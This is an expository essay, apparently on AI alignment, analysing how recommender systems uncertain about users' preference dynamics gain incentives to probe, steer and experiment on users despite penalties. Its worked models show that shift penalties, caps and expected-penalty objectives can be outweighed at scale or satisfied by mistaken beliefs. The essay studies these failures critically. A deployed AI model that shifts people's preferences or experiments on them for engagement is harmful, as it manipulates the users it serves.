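# Bayesian uncertainty about how people's preferences change, and the incentive to experiment on users

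## Background: preference dynamics, penalties and beliefs about them

A recommender system is a program that chooses which items to show a person, usually to maximise clicks, viewing time or some other measure of engagement. Its choices can also change what the person likes. For example, a viewer of a video service may have a mild taste for true-crime series that grows a little with each episode. A recommender that maximises long-run engagement may gain by strengthening that taste, because a keener viewer watches more. The designers can penalise it for doing so, but to compute the penalty they need a model of how this viewer's tastes change, and they have only rough estimates. The recommender could improve the estimates by experimenting on the viewer, but the experiments may themselves change the tastes that the penalty is meant to protect.

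A person's *preference dynamics* are the rule by which their preferences change over time, including in response to what a system shows or says. One can write them as a transition rule,

P(u_next | u, action, θ),

which gives the probability of each possible next preference, given the current preference u, the system's action and the person's *sensitivity* θ, meaning how far a given exposure moves the preference. For the viewer, put the taste for true crime on a scale from 0 to 100 and let

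u_next = u + d + θa + noise,

where a is 1 if the service shows an episode and 0 if it does not, and d is the drift that would happen anyway. Without the episode, and leaving the noise aside, the taste would go to u + d. That course is the *baseline*. A *preference shift* is a change measured against it, so one episode shifts this viewer by θ points. If the recommender earns more from a keen viewer than from a lukewarm one, it has a *control incentive* over the taste: it can raise its objective by changing that variable.

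The recommender does not know θ. It has a *posterior*, the probabilities it gives to rival hypotheses after seeing its data. It can average the penalty for a shift over those hypotheses, weighted by their probabilities, to get an *expected penalty*. A *probe* is an episode whose worth lies at least partly in what it reveals about the viewer. The *value of information* is how much better the recommender expects to do, by its own objective, if it learns something before deciding. An episode has a *dual effect* because it changes both the viewer and how well the recommender will know the viewer. A set of hypotheses is *misspecified* if it does not include the true one. For example, a recommender that considers only viewers whom an episode draws in cannot represent a viewer whom the same episode puts off.

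### Reward functions that change

The usual model of sequential choice in AI is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for moving between states, and one fixed reward function that scores each step. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, replace the single reward function with a family of them. In their dynamic-reward Markov decision process the person has a cognitive state, which covers anything that affects how they evaluate events, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, and the transition rule moves the cognitive state along with the rest of the world. (They use the letter θ for the cognitive state, not for sensitivity. In the notation above it corresponds to u.)

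Their simplest example concerns Bob, who does not want to see conspiracy content. If the system shows it to him, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and then always wants it. The first showing scores −100 because the original Bob judges it, and every later showing scores +100 because the altered Bob does. Two showings cancel out, so over any horizon longer than two steps, a system that maximises the total score will convert him. No policy is best under both Bobs' preferences, and the model alone does not settle which of them the system should serve. Carroll and colleagues also point out that the same numbers can describe a different situation in which the influence looks welcome. A penalty on preference shifts has the same limit, because it measures how far a person's preferences have moved but not whether the change was bad.

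They use "natural reward evolution" to mean the course a person's reward function takes when the system does nothing. A policy influences the person if it leads to a different course. They define an objective as creating an incentive for influence when every optimal policy for it influences the person.

All of this assumes that the system knows the dynamics. Carroll and colleagues argue that this assumption strengthens their conclusion, because the puzzles about whose preferences count remain even with full knowledge. That seems right, but it also means that their system has nothing to learn about the dynamics. A system that is uncertain about them has a further reason to act on the person, because it can learn from how the person's preferences respond.

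### What the recommender does not know

Three quantities in the viewer's transition rule are easy to confuse: what the viewer wants now (u), how exposure changes it (θ), and how it would have changed anyway (d). Suppose the recommender estimates a viewer's taste for true crime at 40, shows an episode, and a week later sees behaviour that fits a taste of 46. The taste may have been 46 all along, and the first estimate poor. The episode may have added 5 points and ordinary drift 1. Or the viewer's friends may have started talking about a famous trial, and the taste would have risen 6 points without the service. The data fit all three explanations equally well, but the recommender changed the viewer's taste only in the second.

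We can't safely assume that preferences stay fixed. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) collects evidence from psychology and economics that preferences change with age, hunger, arousal and scarcity, and simply as the moment of choice approaches. People also tend to value an option more after choosing it, most often when their initial preference was weak or uncertain.

Many deployed methods ignore sensitivity as well. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) examines a contextual bandit, a standard algorithm that learns from users' responses which items suit them. The algorithm treats each user's tastes as a fixed vector, so in effect it considers only θ = 0. When real tastes respond to recommendations, it alters what it is estimating and cannot detect the change. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022)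 describes how hard it is for an observer to tell whether a system has a more accurate model of its users, their tastes have shifted, or the system has trained them to act in ways that suit its objective.

People may also not know their own tastes. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (2026) models consumers who infer what they like from what they have consumed, and how well they do so depends on how their past exposures varied together. A viewer who has only seen true crime with one particular presenter cannot tell whether they like the crime or the presenter. Their ratings may change while their underlying taste stays the same. A change in what someone says they like could therefore be a discovery about their existing taste, and a penalty that treats every such change as a shift in preferences would penalize the service for helping them make that discovery.

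The baseline is also hard to establish, because the viewer either gets the episode or does not, and nobody observes both outcomes. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose two substitutes. The first is the person's initial preferences, which amounts to assuming d = 0. They call this very crude, and note that a system that blindly minimised the distance from it would actively try to keep people's preferences as they were. The second is the course preferences would take under a recommender that picks items at random. This removes the system's deliberate choices, but the person still sees a feed, and they offer it only as an approximation to having no recommender.

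### Averaging the penalty

The recommender has two hypotheses about the viewer, who is either steady (θ = 1) or impressionable (θ = 5). It starts with probability 3/4 on steady and 1/4 on impressionable. The penalty for an episode is the square of the shift it causes, so doubling the shift quadruples the penalty.

One method is to calculate the penalty from a single best estimate of θ. The average sensitivity is 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 5 = 2, which gives a penalty of 2² = 4. The expected penalty, which averages the penalties for the two possible sensitivities, is 3/4 × 1² + 1/4 × 5² = 7. The difference of 3 is the variance of θ, because the average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance. The two methods would agree in this example if the penalty were proportional to the shift. Because the penalty is squared, using the single estimate leaves out the chance that the viewer is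 much more impressionable than average.

Bayes' rule updates these probabilities when new evidence arrives. It multiplies each hypothesis's prior probability by the probability that hypothesis gave to what happened, then rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose that after one episode an impressionable viewer looks for another with probability 0.6, and a steady viewer with probability 0.2. If the viewer looks for another, the products are 1/4 × 0.6 = 0.15 for impressionable and 3/4 × 0.2 = 0.15 for steady, so the two hypotheses become equally likely, and the expected penalty for a further episode rises from 7 to 13. If the viewer doesn't, the products are 1/4 × 0.4 = 0.10 and 3/4 × 0.8 = 0.60, so the probability of "impressionable" falls to 1/7 and the expected penalty to about 4.4.

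On average, learning does not change the expected penalty of a fixed action. The recommender expects the first result with probability 0.3 and the second with probability 0.7, and 0.3 × 13 + 0.7 × 4.43 is 7, the same as before. Learning helps only by letting the recommender act differently in the two cases.

### What information is worth

Suppose a further episode brings engagement worth 6, on the same scale as the penalty, while a neutral item brings 0 and changes nobody's preferences. For simplicity, the penalty for each episode covers only the preference change that episode itself causes. Under the recommender's starting beliefs, the episode has an expected value of 6 − 7 = −1, so the recommender shows the neutral item. Now suppose it could first learn, without any loss, whether this viewer is the type who seeks out more. It would still show the neutral item to a viewer who does, but it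 would show the episode to one who doesn't, with an expected value of 6 − 4.43 = 1.57. The probability that the viewer doesn't is 0.7, so the information is worth 0.7 × 1.57 ≈ 1.1.

That number cannot be negative, by a theorem usually credited to the statistician I. J. Good, who proved it in 1967. If an observation costs nothing, the expected utility of looking before choosing is at least as high as that of choosing straight away, and it is strictly higher unless the same choice would be best whatever the result. This is because picking the best act for each result cannot do worse than picking one act for all of them. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces the idea to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson. Leonard Savage proved the theorem independently in 1954. In related work from the same period, David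 Blackwell studied when one experiment serves every decision-maker at least as well as another, and Ronald Howard worked out in 1966 how much a decision-maker should pay to remove a given uncertainty.

Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, state two of the conditions for Good's theorem: the observation must have no drawback that the agent recognises, and making it must not affect any event on which the success of the available acts depends. Probing a viewer can violate both, because the probe itself incurs a penalty and changes the taste that determines how well later recommendations are received. Good's theorem therefore gives no general reason to probe a person. Whether a probe is worthwhile depends on how much it changes the person and how many later choices the answer will guide.

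### Control that also learns

Engineers encountered this problem in machines before it appeared in recommenders. In 1960 and 1961, Alexander Feldbaum observed that a controller acting on an uncertain process must both direct the process towards the objective and perturb it to learn what it is controlling, so that future control improves (recounted in Corva, 2026, *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference*). Feldbaum named this dual control. Yaakov Bar-Shalom and Edison Tse later formally defined a control as having a dual effect if it influences the remaining uncertainty about the state as well as the state itself.

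Klenske and Hennig (2015), in *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, work through a very small case. A simplified version has a quantity x that the controller wants at zero, and x_next = x + ba + noise, where a is the action and b its unknown effect. The controller pays for the square of the next x plus U times the square of the action. Let its belief about b have mean μ and variance σ². A controller that plugs in the mean, a practice known as certainty equivalence, chooses

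a = −μx / (U + μ²).

A "cautious" controller minimises the cost averaged over its belief, and chooses

a = −μx / (U + μ² + σ²).

With x = 10, U = 1, and the mean of 2 and variance of 3 from the viewer example, the first controller acts with force 4 and the second, cautious one with force 2.5. If the variance rises to 95, the cautious controller's force falls to 0.2. It then acts too weakly to learn much, so the variance stays high. Control theorists call this the turn-off phenomenon. The same thing happens to the recommender above. Because it averages its penalty, it shows the neutral item and gathers no evidence about θ, so its beliefs and its choice are the same the next day. The plug-in version would have shown the episode immediately, because 6 exceeds 4, and would have learned from the response even though learning played no part in its choice.

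Neither controller probes on purpose. Deliberate probing appears when the controller plans at least two steps ahead and accounts for how its current action will change its later beliefs. In the two-step case that Klenske and Hennig computed, the expected cost of the first action was lowest on either side of zero, not at zero, so the best plan was to disturb the system somewhat in order to learn. Most larger problems can't be solved exactly, so practical methods approximate the solution. Deliberate probing is still a concern for penalties, because averaging a penalty over uncertainty makes a short-sighted agent cautious but can give a far-sighted agent a reason to experiment.

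### Learning about people, or making them predictable

A system can reduce its uncertainty about a person by asking, watching or intervening. Asking is the most direct way to learn u, but the question can influence the answer. People favour a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear the equivalent death rate, and Kanwal and Tran conclude from a large literature on such effects that eliciting a preference is itself an intervention that helps form it. Answers also provide little information about θ, since few people could report how much ten more episodes would change their preferences.

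Watching means using the record of what people did. It takes little effort and adds no new exposure, but it leaves the three unknowns hard to separate, especially when the service has always shown a viewer the same kind of thing. The service was also influencing the viewer while the record was being collected. *Learning Recommendations While Influencing Interests* (2018) models a system that makes a sequence of recommendations to learn a user's interests and shifts those interests in the process.

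Intervening means changing what people see in order to compare outcomes, for instance by showing the episode to some randomly chosen viewers and withholding it from others. This is the surest way to separate θ from d, at least as an average over a group, and also the one that most clearly acts on people. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022) make the same distinction for firms in *Performative Power*. A firm that trains on historical data adapts to its users as they are, whereas one that chooses its model through randomised experiments or A/B tests (comparisons of two versions on live users) can also learn which version changes users in more profitable ways.

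A recommender can also reduce its uncertainty by making its users more predictable, a point that *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* credits to Stuart Russell. If a viewer picks true crime half the time and comedy half the time, a program that always guesses true crime is wrong half the time. If recommendations push the viewer to pick true crime 95 per cent of the time, the same guess is wrong only 5 per cent of the time, even though the program has learned nothing more about the viewer's original preferences. Shmueli and Tafti (2020), in *How to "Improve" Prediction Using Behavior Modification*, call this making predictions come true, and ask whether it can mask poor predictive ability.

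Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, give a formula that separates the two routes. Let D(k) be the data that arise while the current model k is running, and D(m) the data that would arise under a new model m. Then

Risk(m, D(m)) = Risk(m, D(k)) + [Risk(m, D(m)) − Risk(m, D(k))],

where risk is average prediction error. They call reducing the first term learning and reducing the bracket steering. For the viewer pushed towards true crime, the sum is 5 = 50 + (5 − 50), and all the improvement is steering. Compare a model which notices that the viewer watches comedy at lunch and true crime in the evening. It might reach 5 per cent error on the old data, and then the bracket is zero. So there is a rough check available: run the new model on data from before its deployment and see whether the gain survives. It is only rough, because ordinary drift can also make old data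 a poor guide.

How much steering can achieve depends on how much people respond. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner define "sensitivity", a population-level quantity related to θ, as a bound ε on how far the data distribution moves per unit of change in the model. If ε = 0, steering is impossible and only learning remains. Hardt and colleagues show that a firm's power to change its participants' behaviour limits what it can gain by steering them.

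Steering users also makes their data less useful later. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) proves bounds on how well a model generalizes from existing users to potential ones when both react to its predictions. It finds a basic trade-off between changing the world and learning from it. In the worst case, existing users behave as predicted while the wider population does the opposite. If a service's current users have started to behave as it predicted, its error rate on them may make it look much better at predicting new users than it is.

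## A worked model: when testing a user pays despite the penalty

The recommender with the averaged penalty withheld the episode because its calculation covered only that episode and left out how the recommender could use the viewer's response in later weeks. We can use a small model with invented numbers to work out how much those later weeks matter.

A service has one item. Showing it to a user for one period earns the service 1, and withholding it earns 0. Each showing shifts a *pliable* user's preferences, which incurs a penalty of 10. A *stable* user's preferences do not respond, so there is no penalty. The agent, the program that decides whether to show the item, starts with a probability of one half on each type. One showing therefore has an expected penalty of 5 and an expected value of 1 − 5 = −4. An agent that looks one step ahead withholds the item. It learns nothing about the user's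 type, so it withholds the item in every later period too.

### One user, many periods

Now let the agent plan over T periods, and suppose that one showing reveals the user's type. The first showing is a probe with an expected value of −4. If the user turns out to be pliable, the agent stops. If the user is stable, it shows the item in each of the remaining T − 1 periods and earns 1 each time. The plan is worth

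−4 + 0.5(T − 1).

This is zero at T = 9, 0.5 at T = 10 and 45.5 at T = 100. When there are ten or more periods, the agent tests the user, even though the penalty and the agent's starting beliefs are unchanged.

An agent with a more pessimistic prior still tests if the horizon is long enough. If it is 90 per cent sure the user is pliable, it expects to lose 8 on the test and gain 0.1 in each later period, so it tests when it has at least 82 periods. Many agents have no fixed end date and instead discount the future, multiplying each period's reward by a factor γ for every step of delay. For them, γ/(1 − γ) replaces T − 1, and under the earlier prior the test is worthwhile when γ is above 8/9. At γ = 0.99, a common setting in reinforcement learning, the expected net gain is 45.5, as before.

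Wieland's *Learning by Doing and the Value of Optimal Experimentation* uses a computer to solve a richer problem, in which an agent controls a quantity y = α + βx + noise without knowing α or β. If y is the change in a viewer's taste and x the exposure, α corresponds to the drift d and β to the sensitivity θ. Wieland compared the best long-run policy with a myopic one, which picks whatever looks best for the current period. An agent following the best policy experimented substantially under a wide range of starting beliefs. The myopic agent often settled on a wrong belief because the action it kept choosing produced results that fitted that belief. In 1972, Edward Prescott had found little difference between the two policies except under very high uncertainty, but only the slope was unknown in that problem. An agent that has to separate drift from sensitivity has more reason to vary what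 it shows.

### Many users, one answer

Suppose N users all share one type, and the agent tests one of them in the first period. The answer now guides what it shows to everybody, and the test is worth

−4 + 0.5N(T − 1).

With nine users, two periods are enough to make testing worthwhile. With a million users and 100 periods, the second term is 49.5 million. If the penalty is D instead of 10, the value of testing becomes (1 − D/2) + 49.5 million, so D would have to exceed about 99 million to stop the test.

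A penalty of that size would also make the service useless. Outside a test, the agent shows the item only when D times the probability of "pliable" is less than 1, so it would have to assign odds of more than 99 million to one that its users were stable before showing them anything. Making the agent's objective short-sighted has a similar problem of scale, because with a million users the test is still worthwhile at any discount factor above about 0.000008.

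At the opposite extreme from a shared type, each user's type is independent of everyone else's, so a test on one gives no information about the rest. The value of testing a user then doesn't depend on N, and at T = 100 each test is worth 45.5. The agent tests all million people separately, instead of just one as with a shared type, and expects to shift 500,000 of them. Real populations lie somewhere between these extremes, and the more users have in common, the fewer of them the agent needs to test.

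Medical statisticians know this calculation well. They call the future patients whose benefit can justify a trial the "patient horizon", and they have discussed designs based on it for some fifty years, according to *Determination of the optimal sample size for a clinical trial*. In the example in *Value of information methods to design a clinical trial*, if the population is below about 3,000, it is best to run no trial and approve the treatment on prior belief alone. Above that, the best trial size grows roughly with the square root of the population.

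Feit and Berman (2018), in *Test & Roll*, find the same square root in marketing. A firm shows two versions of, say, an email to two small groups and sends the better one to everybody else. Let s be the spread of individual responses and σ the firm's prior uncertainty about each version's average. The most profitable size for each group is

n = √(N/4 · (s/σ)² + (3/4 · (s/σ)²)²) − 3/4 · (s/σ)².

If s is ten times σ, that comes to 431 people per group for a firm with 10,000 customers and 4,926 for a firm with a million. The larger firm tests about 1 per cent of its customers, compared with almost 9 per cent for the smaller one, but it experiments on about eleven times as many people.

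### Shifts that last

So far the agent has paid once for each shift. A preference that has moved may stay where it is, and a stricter designer could charge 10 in every period until T. The test then carries an expected penalty of 5T, and its value is

1 − 5T + 0.5N(T − 1).

For one user this is negative however long the horizon, because the penalty grows ten times as fast as the expected earnings. The stricter rule therefore protects a user whose answer is useful only for that user, but it does much less for people who resemble others. At T = 100 the fixed part is −499 and each user who shares the type adds 49.5, so eleven users are enough to make testing worthwhile. A longer horizon never reduces the number required below eleven. To deter testing when a million users share the type, the penalty would have to exceed about 990,000 per period.

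A shift that fades falls between the two rules. If it shrinks by a tenth each period, the penalties for a pliable user total about 100, and the agent's expected penalty is half that. Testing a single user over 100 periods is then worth about 0.5, which makes it barely worthwhile.

How quickly such shifts fade is an empirical question that simulations cannot settle, because their designers choose the answer. In *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025), a simulated platform tries a random recommendation every 18 steps, and users who are still clicking undergo sudden drifts in opinion. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) uses a similar policy that explores every five steps. There the pull away from a user's innate opinion can be temporary, but the model assumes that every user has an innate opinion.

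Under the stricter rule, the agent also receives no penalty for the part of a shift that lasts beyond the planning horizon T, however much it harms the person.

### Where the gain comes from

In the true-crime example, learning left the average expected penalty of a further episode where it was. The same holds for any fixed plan, one that does not depend on what the agent learns. Let c(θ) be the penalty the plan incurs with a user of type θ, and let r be the reading that the agent takes after the test. Averaging the later expected penalty over the possible readings gives

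Σ_r P(r) Σ_θ P(θ | r) c(θ) = Σ_θ c(θ) Σ_r P(r, θ) = Σ_θ P(θ) c(θ),

which is the expected penalty before the test. In the model, the expected penalty of a further showing rises to 10 half the time and falls to 0 half the time, and the average is still 5. Beliefs with this property form what mathematicians call a martingale: as Wieland explains, the agent does not expect its beliefs to change in any predictable direction.

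At T = 100, a plan to show the item in all 99 remaining periods has an expected value of 99 × (1 − 5) = −396, and a plan never to show it is worth 0. Neither value depends on whether the agent looks at the reading. Only a plan that shows the item after one reading and withholds it after the other gets 49.5.

The expected total penalty is 0 if the agent holds back and 5 if it tests. Testing is still worthwhile for the agent because it brings 50.5 in expected earnings, 1 from the test itself and 49.5 from showing the item afterwards to users who prove stable. In this model, experimenting on people therefore reduces harm only if the agent would otherwise have shown the item to everybody untested.

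An auditor can use the identity to check the agent's beliefs. The auditor records the agent's expected penalty for one fixed plan before and after each of many tests, and the two averages should agree. If the later average is regularly lower, either the prior was too pessimistic or the agent is interpreting ambiguous results in its own favour. If it is regularly higher, the agent underestimated the harm before testing. The check cannot detect delayed effects that the agent's beliefs leave out, because neither average includes them.

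### Readings that can be wrong

A service cannot observe a shift in someone's preferences directly, so it has to infer one from clicks, ratings or survey answers. Suppose each time the agent shows the item, it gets a reading of "shift" or "no shift" that is right 80 per cent of the time for both types of user. Apart from what it would learn, the agent should show the item only if 10 times the probability that the user is "pliable" is less than 1, which means a probability below 10 per cent.

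After one "no shift" reading, the probability of "pliable" is

0.5 × 0.2 / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.2.

After one "no shift" reading, the expected penalty falls from 5 to 2, but showing the item is still worth 1 − 2 = −1. After one "shift" reading, the probability of a shift rises to 0.8, which strengthens the case for withholding the item. The agent therefore withholds it in the next period after either reading. Two "no shift" readings lower the probability to 1/17, or about 6 per cent. Showing the item is then worth about 0.41, so the agent starts to show it.

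Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz pointed out in 1984 that a little information can be worth nothing. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, explains that when an agent has a limited number of possible actions, each is best over a range of beliefs, so information that leaves the agent's belief within the same range is useless. Here "withhold" is best for every probability from 0.1 to 1, and the agent starts near the middle of that range.

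The first test still has a dual effect. One reading lowers entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty, about the type from 1 bit to 0.72 bits, whether or not the agent can use the result.

How much noise discourages testing depends on how far the agent plans. One that considers a single test and no more sees a loss of 4 and no prospect of acting differently, so it leaves the user alone. One that plans two tests accepts the first for the sake of the second. If it needs two "no shift" readings in a row and then stops checking, the plan is worth

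−4 − 0.5 + 0.14(T − 2).

The 0.5 is the loss on the second showing, which happens half the time. The 0.14 is the chance of two "no shift" readings, 0.34, multiplied by 0.41. The total turns positive at T = 35, compared with T = 10 when readings are perfect. An agent that keeps checking, and stops as soon as the number of "shift" readings catches up with the number of "no shift" readings, already has a positive total at T = 20.

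On a large platform, noise hardly matters. Testing two of a million users at once and acting only if both readings are "no shift" loses the agent 8 and returns an expected 13.9 million over 100 periods. The agent would want many more than two tests for a decision of that size, but the number grows only with the logarithm of the population, because each further reading cuts the chance of a wrong conclusion by a roughly constant factor. In Feit and Berman's model, the number grows faster, with the square root of the population, because the difference between the two versions they compare can be arbitrarily small, and a larger firm finds it worthwhile to detect smaller differences.

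### Strong probes and weak ones

A cautious designer might hope that the agent would experiment gently, with a brief exposure to many people in place of a heavy exposure for a few. The arithmetic of information mostly favours heavy exposure. In the linear rule u_next = u + d + θa + noise, let the drift be known, let the exposure a take any size, and let the noise have variance Q. If the agent's uncertainty about θ has variance σ² before the showing, the updating rule that Klenske and Hennig give for this kind of system leads to

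1/σ²_new = 1/σ² + a²/Q.

The left side is the precision of the estimate. The showing adds a²/Q to it, so the information gained grows with the square of the dose. With σ² = Q = 1, a full dose of a = 1 halves the variance. A tenth of that dose reduces the variance only to 0.99, and the agent needs 100 such users to halve it.

The two-type model behaves the same way. Suppose the noise is normally distributed, and a pliable user's shift at the full dose is large enough relative to that noise to make a reading 80 per cent accurate. At a tenth of the dose, accuracy falls to about 53 per cent, and a single reading of "no shift" lowers the probability that the user is pliable only from 50 to 47 per cent.

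Whether the agent prefers one strong probe or a hundred weak ones depends on the form of the penalty. If the penalty is proportional to the shift, testing 100 users at a tenth of the dose incurs ten times the total penalty of testing one user at the full dose, so the agent concentrates the test on one person. If the penalty is the square of the shift, as in the true-crime example, each weak probe incurs a hundredth of the penalty, and the totals are equal. Weak probes incur a smaller total penalty only if the penalty rises faster than the square of the shift. With a cubic penalty, for example, their total is a tenth of the strong probe's. A designer who wants gentle tests therefore needs a penalty steeper than the usual quadratic one, which leaves the agent indifferent. Under a quadratic penalty, anything that discourages testing an additional user makes the agent prefer strong doses.

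Gentle tests have their own drawback, since they involve more people. In *How Much to Experiment?*, Kawato and Sakaguchi (2026) study how many of N people to include in a trial of two treatments before giving everyone else the apparent winner. Half of those in the trial get the worse treatment, but a trial that is too small may pick the wrong winner for everyone else. The best trial size rises as the effect gets weaker relative to the noise, approaching but never exceeding N/3.

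That ceiling offers limited protection, since it still allows 333,000 test subjects among a million users. It drops to a fifth of the population in one case where the service tailors the treatment to each person and its estimates improve only slowly with more data. But Kawato and Sakaguchi show that no such ceiling exists when there are three or more treatments whose outcomes differ even slightly in how noisy they are. A recommender chooses among thousands of items, so the ceiling probably doesn't apply to it.

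### The case for an expected penalty

Testing can be justified by the agent's own objective, which includes all the harm it expects the test to do. The agent tests only if the expected benefits outweigh that harm. *Active Uncertainty Reduction for Human-Robot Interaction* (Hu and Fisac, 2022) states that an optimal policy of this kind probes people only as far as probing improves its expected performance. Other methods add a bonus for information to the agent's objective, and a badly chosen bonus can make an agent probe when the answer is of no use to it. An agent with an expected penalty and no bonus stops testing when nothing more it could learn would change its choice. In the two-type model with perfect readings, it tests one person out of a million, once.

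If the users are in fact stable, an agent that never tests forgoes a million units in every period to avoid a harm that would never have happened. The item might be a reading course or a reminder to take medicine. Suppose the 1 is a benefit to the user as well as a gain to the service. Then someone who did not know their own type would accept the test for their own sake if there were ten or more periods, because they would be weighing the same −4 against the same 0.5 per period.

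This argument fails for tests that are worth running only because of N. With nine users and two periods, the person tested faces an expected loss of 3.5 and the other eight share the gain. If the type is pliable, the person tested is worse off and nobody gains, because the agent then withholds the item from everyone. Summing over users obscures this because it lets gains to others offset one person's loss. Clinical trials have the same structure, but participants agree to take part and the gain goes to patients. In a recommender, the 1 usually stands for engagement. An expected penalty therefore works best when the earnings measure something users want, gains and losses are weighted correctly, and the beliefs about people are sound. The agent's calculation assumes all three.

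### A price on shifts and a cap on them

An expected penalty still allows influence when the gain is large enough. A designer could set a limit instead. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue for limits wherever a requirement on a machine-learning system is not negotiable. They point out that a penalty coefficient sets how much gain offsets a given harm, and that the resulting level of harm is a by-product. Lowering the coefficient relaxes the requirement, but the change can pass for routine tuning. Outsiders can check and contest a stated limit.

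They also give an example in which no penalty coefficient leads to the solution that the limit would give. The one-step agent behaves similarly. If showing the item once to a pliable user causes one unit of shift, and the penalty is k per unit, then showing the item with probability s has a value of s(1 − 0.5k). The agent always shows the item when k is below 2, never shows it when k is above 2, and is indifferent when k is exactly 2. No value of k makes the agent aim for an expected shift of 0.1, whereas a limit can require it.

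The cap's effect depends on whether the designer applies it before or after the agent draws users at random. Suppose no user's expected shift may exceed 0.1 over the whole run, and showing a user the item causes an expected shift of 0.5. If the cap applies before the draw, the agent can draw each user with probability 0.2, which makes everyone's expected shift 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. The cap then permits the full dose for 200,000 people. If the cap applies after the draw, to each person the agent is about to expose, the full dose is over the limit for everyone, whatever N and T are. The agent can still give everybody a fifth of the dose if smaller doses are possible.

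The table compares the rules for a million users of the same type over 100 periods. It assumes that the first period reveals the type, and that when a cap is the only rule, the agent maximises its earnings within that cap.

| Rule | Choice in the first period | Expected shift, all users together | Largest shift for one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of 10 per unit | Full dose to 1 user | 0.5 | 1 |
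| Cap of 0.1 on the expected shift, applied before a random draw | Full dose to 200,000 users | 100,000 | 1 |
| Cap of 0.1 applied after the draw, full dose only | Nobody | 0 | 0 |
| Cap of 0.1 applied after the draw, smaller doses possible | A fifth of the dose to everyone | 100,000 | 0.2 |
| Price of 10 and a cap of 0.1 after the draw, smaller doses possible | A fifth of the dose to about 25 users | 2.5 | 0.2 |

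A penalty alone permits any amount of harm to one person if enough others benefit. A cap on each person's shift prevents that, but it permits a small shift in everybody because the agent isn't penalized for harm below the limit. Using both, as in the last row, works better than either alone. By the square rule, 25 users at a fifth of the dose provide as much information as one user at the full dose. The total shift is five times what the penalty alone would produce, but no one's shift exceeds 0.2.

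Ramirez and colleagues concede that limits also have problems. Optimising under a limit can be hard, and a system that meets the limit on its training data may exceed it on new data. A penalty may also suit a quantity that is only one goal among several.

An expected shift is also only an average. The users in the second row have an expected shift of 0.1, but if they are pliable, one in five of them shifts by a full unit and the rest do not shift at all. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*, study a stricter limit, a budget of damage that the agent must not exceed in any run. The agent has to track how much of the budget remains, because it can't tell when to stop from the current situation alone. With a budget of zero per person, the agent in the two-type model can't test anyone while its users might be pliable, so it never finds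 out whether they are stable. With a budget of one unit per person and no penalty, it shows the item to all million users in the first period, and there is an even chance that it shifts every one of them.

Another weakness of penalties and caps on expected shifts is that both rely on the agent's own beliefs. If the agent wrongly gives "pliable" a probability of 1 per cent, it calculates an expected penalty of 0.1 and an expected shift of 0.01 per showing. It then shows the item to everyone without testing, and complies with either rule. A limit on the dose, such as one experimental item per person per month, does not depend on those beliefs, but someone other than the agent must decide how large a dose is acceptable.

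## A recommender penalised with a learned model of its users

An agent's beliefs about how people change can come from a service's existing record of what it showed users and what they clicked. In their 2022 paper on induced preference shifts, Carroll and colleagues train a model of preference dynamics on such a record, use it to forecast how a new recommender would shift its users' preferences, and penalise the recommender for the predicted shift. This method requires no new experiment on users. Most earlier simulations of recommenders relied on dynamics that researchers wrote by hand.

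### From clicks to preferences

At each step the recommender shows a slate, which is a list of items, and the user picks one. The user's preferences u and each item x are vectors, and engagement is their product, xᵀu. It is large when the item points in the same direction as the preferences. The recommender sees the slate and the choice but never sees u, so the method needs a choice model that connects them:

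P(x | s, u) ∝ P(s = x) · exp(β xᵀu).

Here P(s = x) is the item's share of the slate, and β measures how consistently people follow their preferences. Suppose a slate is half true crime and half comedy, and a viewer's engagement would be 0.8 with true crime and 0.2 with comedy. The viewer picks true crime 65 per cent of the time if β is 1 and 92 per cent of the time if β is 4.

Carroll and colleagues assume that the designer knows this rule, including β. Without that assumption, the designer could not tell from the clicks whether a viewer who goes from 65 to 92 per cent has developed a stronger taste for true crime or is following the same taste more consistently. When they gave the method a moderately wrong choice model, it still estimated preferences well, though its estimates got worse as the error grew. A wrong choice model also predicted clicks less accurately, which a designer could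 notice. Even the right model leaves some ambiguity, because different beliefs about a user's preferences can predict the same clicks.

The model of the dynamics is a small transformer, the kind of neural network that language models use. It takes a user's past slates and choices and outputs a probability distribution over the user's next preferences. The choice model converts that distribution into a prediction of the next click, and training adjusts the network to raise the predicted probability of the actual click. The training data don't include users' true preferences, so the network can only learn preferences, and a pattern of change in them, that fit the clicks.

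### Forecasting the effect of a new feed

The trained network can simulate a user. The designer gives it a real user's history, and it outputs a belief about that user's next preferences. The new recommender then produces a slate, and the program draws a simulated choice from the network's predictions. The program adds the slate and the choice to the history and repeats the process up to the chosen horizon. Averaging many runs gives a forecast of the user's preferences under a recommender that nobody has deployed.

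This forecast starts from the user's current preferences, which earlier recommendations may already have changed. Carroll and colleagues therefore add a second task, estimating what the user's preferences would have been if a different recommender had served them from the beginning. One network infers the initial preferences from later behaviour, and another simulates forward from them. In their tests, the results were somewhat worse on this task than on forecasting. They attribute this to inexact estimates of the initial preferences and to the difference between the recommender that produced the data and the hypothetical one.

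### The penalised objective

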